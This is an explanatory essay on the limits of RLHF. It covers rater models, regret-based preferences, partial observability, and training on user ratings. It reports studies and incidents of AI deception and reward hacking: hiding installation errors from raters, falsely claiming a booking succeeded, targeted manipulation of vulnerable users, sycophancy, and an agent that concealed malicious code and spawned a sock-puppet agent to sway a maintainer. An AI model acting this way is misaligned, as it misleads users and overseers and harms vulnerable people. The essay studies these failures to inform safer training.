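Christiano and colleagues took theirs from the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and is the Boltzmann rule for two options. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two outputs, raters choose A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The analogy is helpful, but it also shows where the formula goes beyond the data. A chess player who wins more often is stronger more or less by definition, but an output that people choose more often is better only if they choose well.

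As a model of error, the formula implies that raters tend to choose the better output but make random mistakes, which become rarer as the gap between the outputs grows. If A is better by 5, they should choose B only 0.7% of the time. Christiano and colleagues thought this too strict, because people make some errors however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which raises the figure to 5.6%. Random answers are equally likely to favour either output, so raters in this model still choose the better one more often.

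No set of answers, however large, can confirm that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything a person does, including choosing between two outputs. If one rater tends to choose the output that is better by her own standards, a rater with the opposite reward function who tends to choose the worse one by hers would give the same answers with the same probabilities on every pair.

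### Why judging may be more reliable than doing

Nobody seriously expects raters to prefer the worse output on purpose. Defenders of comparisons can accept the theorem and say that comparisons still need an assumption, but a more modest one than IRL needs. It is easier to believe that people usually recognise the better of two outputs than that they usually act well.

The woman in the café, for example, orders cake at seven lunches out of ten, so a Boltzmann model of her orders implies that she prefers it. If somebody asked her one morning which of two past lunches had served her better, she might choose the salad nine times out of ten, because there would be no cake in front of her. Similarly, a doctor who gives in to patients who demand antibiotics may easily see that a colleague should have refused. The players who crashed in Lunar Lander could surely have recognised a good landing.

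People who only judge options avoid many errors of skill and self-control. The training data also records exactly which two options the rater saw. For a single pair of outputs, the fitted reward will rank the better one higher as long as raters choose it more than half the time.

Comparisons avoid the errors people make when acting but not when judging, which probably explains much of the success of RLHF. But raters can still like an output for the wrong reason, miss something that happened out of sight, or fail to foresee an answer's consequences.

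### An answer that flatters

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his first novel is ready to send to publishers. One answer tells him that the middle third drags. The other tells him that the book is wonderful. The accurate answer is better by 1, but the praise adds 1.5 to the appeal of its rival. Raters therefore respond as if the flattering answer were better by 0.5, and choose it with probability

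$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

The fitted reward will be higher for the flattering answer, and collecting more comparisons will not correct this. After 100 comparisons, the estimated advantage of flattery will be about 0.5, give or take 0.4. After 10,000, the estimate will still be about 0.5, with a margin of error of only 0.04, although the correct figure is −1. Allowing for random answers makes the error slightly larger. If 10% of answers are treated as random, some of the votes for the accurate answer count as accidents, and the estimated advantage of flattery rises to about 0.56.

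Training then exaggerates the raters' preference. With the reward and penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by the exponential of the difference in their rewards divided by $\lambda$. If the flattering answer's reward is 0.5 higher, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the original model gave the two answers equally often, the odds of flattery become $e^{0.5/0.1} \approx 148$ to 1. More than a third of the raters' votes went to the accurate answer, but the trained model gives it less than 1% of the time.

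A designer who knew that praise added 1.5 could subtract it. Experiments could measure how strongly praise affects raters by adding it to otherwise identical answers, but they could not establish that the effect is an error, because the raters' choices would be the same whether or not it is one. A first-time novelist, for example, might need encouragement to keep writing, in which case some of that 1.5 belongs in the reward.

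### What raters are judging

The formula can also misdescribe how raters judge clips of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters respond to the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this is often false. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash is only scraped. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

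Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge the regret of each clip, meaning how far it falls short of the best that was possible from where it began. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*$ is the highest value achievable from a state. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 50. The first car could have avoided any loss, but ends where it is bound to lose 50, so its regret is $0 - (0 - 50) = 50$. The second car begins where a scrape is the best it can hope for, and manages that, so its regret is $-1 - (-1 + 0) = 0$. If raters compare totals, they should choose the first clip 73% of the time. If they compare regret, they should almost never choose it.

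To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues taught participants recruited online a game in which a van makes deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller gains and losses along the way. Each participant practised, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had apparently misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

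| Assumed rule | Prediction error | Equivalent average probability of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret rule predicted people's choices better than the total-reward rule, although neither predicted them well. When Knox and colleagues used all the data to learn a reward function, both rules led to nearly perfect deliveries. With small samples, the regret rule succeeded more often. They had collected part of the data specifically to improve the total-reward rule's results, and without that part, it did worse than driving at random.

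One reason is that comparing totals can hide the goal. Suppose the van loses 1 point of reward with every step, so it should finish quickly. If a machine adds 2 points to the reward for every step, the totals for any two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, and the rule predicts the same answers from raters. But the van now gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the destination and drive around for ever. Engineers can prevent this by making every run equally long.

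Risk causes another problem. A bet with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10 is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A rater who always picks the higher total will rank winning above not betting, and not betting above losing, whichever the prize is, so you can't tell from her answers whether to bet. A rater who judged regret would prefer clips of betting when the prize is 11, even if the bet lost, and clips of declining when it is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies.

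However, judging by regret is hard for raters, because they have to know what the best behaviour would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that expecting this is less realistic when raters lack expertise. Someone who thinks that antibiotics cure viral infections will see no regret in prescribing them for one, and a machine that uses this rule will learn that prescribing them was right. The researchers could compare the two rules in the experiment only because they had told everyone what the van was supposed to achieve.

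### What raters cannot see

Even expert raters can only judge what they are shown. A user who asks a chatbot to research something online doesn't see most of the pages it reads, and a developer who asks it to install software may see only a summary.

An earlier theorem shows that if raters see everything and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons of complete runs determine each run's total reward up to a constant. That is enough to find the best policy. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this result and ask what happens if raters see only part of each run and fill in the rest from their beliefs.

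In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install a program and can redirect any error messages away from the log. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because the user will waste time discovering it. Not trying is worth 0. When the log contains nothing about the program, raters think there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so they value an empty log at −1.2.

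| What the assistant does | Average value | Average value as raters see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors in the log | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 |

A system trained on these raters' comparisons will learn to hide errors, even though the raters are not careless and already suspect that errors are sometimes hidden. Training would stop rewarding the system for hiding errors only if the raters believed that more than 83% of empty logs concealed a failure.

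Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the policy makes raters overestimate how well it has done, so it looks better than an honest policy. This requires no intention to deceive, since training reinforces whatever raters choose. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which a system wastes effort on proving that it has done well. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's. An assistant might fill the log with details the user would rather not read, because raters distrust a short log.

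They prove that if ordinary RLHF would consider a policy best when it is not, that policy must show at least one of these two faults compared with a policy that is best but that RLHF would reject. The proof assumes that what raters see is fully determined by what happened. The result also applies to DPO.

A better model of raters' errors can help. Lang and colleagues tried four small versions of the installation problem in which ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy. When they gave the machine a correct model of what raters saw and believed, it found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so raters' answers reveal only an average of the values they place on the two cases.

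Where no such gap remains, Lang and colleagues prove that a small mistake about raters' beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred reward. This is more encouraging than the results about discounting, because modelling how a rater interprets a log is a much narrower task than modelling her whole psychology. But the machine still needs a model of what each rater would conclude from each possible log, which comparisons alone don't provide. Lang and colleagues also assume that raters are Boltzmann-rational given their beliefs, an assumption they call optimistic.

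### Learning whom to manipulate

Paid raters are expensive, so companies also want to train systems on users' ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings cost nothing and reflect what each user wants. But users may be upset, tempted or eager for approval when they press the button, so their ratings lose much of the advantage that judgements have over behaviour as evidence of preferences.

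In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In most settings, a copy of the same model played the users and rated the replies. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted permission to do something harmful and rewarded it for agreeing. It learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned similar ones.

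Not everyone would reward such a therapist, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the users easy to exploit. If the model had to give everyone the same answer, the ratings of the other 98% would outweigh theirs. But it could distinguish the two groups by what users had revealed about themselves, and it learned to earn high ratings from both by behaving properly with most users and harmfully with the 2%. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users.

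The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies would earn good ratings. The study therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but gives little evidence of how often real users give them. Paid raters are safer in one respect, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can therefore exploit only the weaknesses that raters tend to share, which probably include enjoying praise.

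A milder version of this happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its published account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

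OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear from its account how much of the problem came from the ratings. But the account does show that users in a trial can prefer a model that its developers soon regard as a mistake. OpenAI discovered the problem quickly because the flattery was widespread. If the model had flattered only one user in fifty, far fewer people could have complained.

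### High scores and real help

In November 2026, Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto, where he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described the limits of RLHF. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that they consider it a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a system for getting a high score and does not teach it to help people. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin introduces the lectures and summarises the evidence that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and that developers who penalise cheating sometimes get models that cheat more cleverly.

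One of Christiano's examples came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. The software's maintainer stood in its way, so the agent hid what it had done. It then created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. Field does not report what in the agent's training led to this, so the incident is weak evidence against comparisons in particular. But it shows an AI system trying to influence the beliefs of the person whose approval it needed, as one would expect from training on such approval, given Lang and colleagues' theorem.

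This warning goes beyond Christiano's earlier argument about inferring goals. In the flattery example, the reward is wrong, and a perfect model of raters' errors would correct it. His newer concern would remain even if the reward were correct for everything raters had judged. A system that aims at the score will help people when helping earns it, but may stop when it finds an easier way to earn it. The two problems make each other worse, because every weakness in a rater's judgement gives the system an easier way to earn the score.

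Christiano said in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* that RLHF "will probably break down at some point", and that it is unclear which of the alternatives will work. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks better grading will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

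### Improving the judges

Developers can change how raters judge as well as model their errors. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either how good a decision was or how well it turned out, and that training and the design of the questions affect which they judge. A company could therefore teach its raters to judge the way its formula assumes. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar when they trained people to compare summaries. IRL has no equivalent, because developers can't train the public before observing its behaviour.

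Raters can also be given more information. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones by raters who see everything, or letting raters question the system about what it did. A rater who tests whether the program runs will not reward a hidden failure. Questioning the system depends on it answering truthfully, which researchers do not yet know how to guarantee. Information is also less useful against flattery, because the novelist's raters may know that his book drags and still find the kinder answer more appealing.

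Language models can help by checking judgements that people get wrong. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations that seemed harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the screening stopped the model from lying about errors, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini recognised open encouragement of drug use much more reliably than this kind of nudge. Mixing in ordinary safety training changed the therapist's behaviour even less, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

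Christiano expects people to depend on AI for such checks anyway, because large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for them to follow. BetaKit notes that this dependence brings its own risks. A model that has learned from human judgements may share the raters' weaknesses, in which case its agreement with them would not be much reassurance that they are right.

Unlike comparisons, a written rule that tells judges to prefer an accurate answer to a pleasing one settles the novelist's case regardless of what 62% of raters chose. The rule is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but people can read it and object to it, unlike the one hidden in the Bradley-Terry formula. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains why developers think such rules can now work. Language models have already learned from text roughly what words like "helpful" and "harmless"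 mean. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher whom Transformer interviewed, says the models understand human values "fairly innately now".

A person or model can understand a principle without following it, and somebody still has to apply it to each answer. Williams and colleagues gave their screening model a set of principles modelled on constitutional AI, but the model did not clearly perform better than it did with a general instruction to look for harm. Whoever interprets the principles also has to decide hard cases, such as how much encouragement a first novel deserves.

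Garriga-Alonso is also optimistic because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, likewise argues that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. The GPT-4o update supports this view, since OpenAI noticed the fault, withdrew the model and identified a likely cause within about a week. But this method corrects only the failures that people notice, and they are much less likely to notice when a system hides its errors from raters or manipulates a small group of users who are happy with the answers they get.
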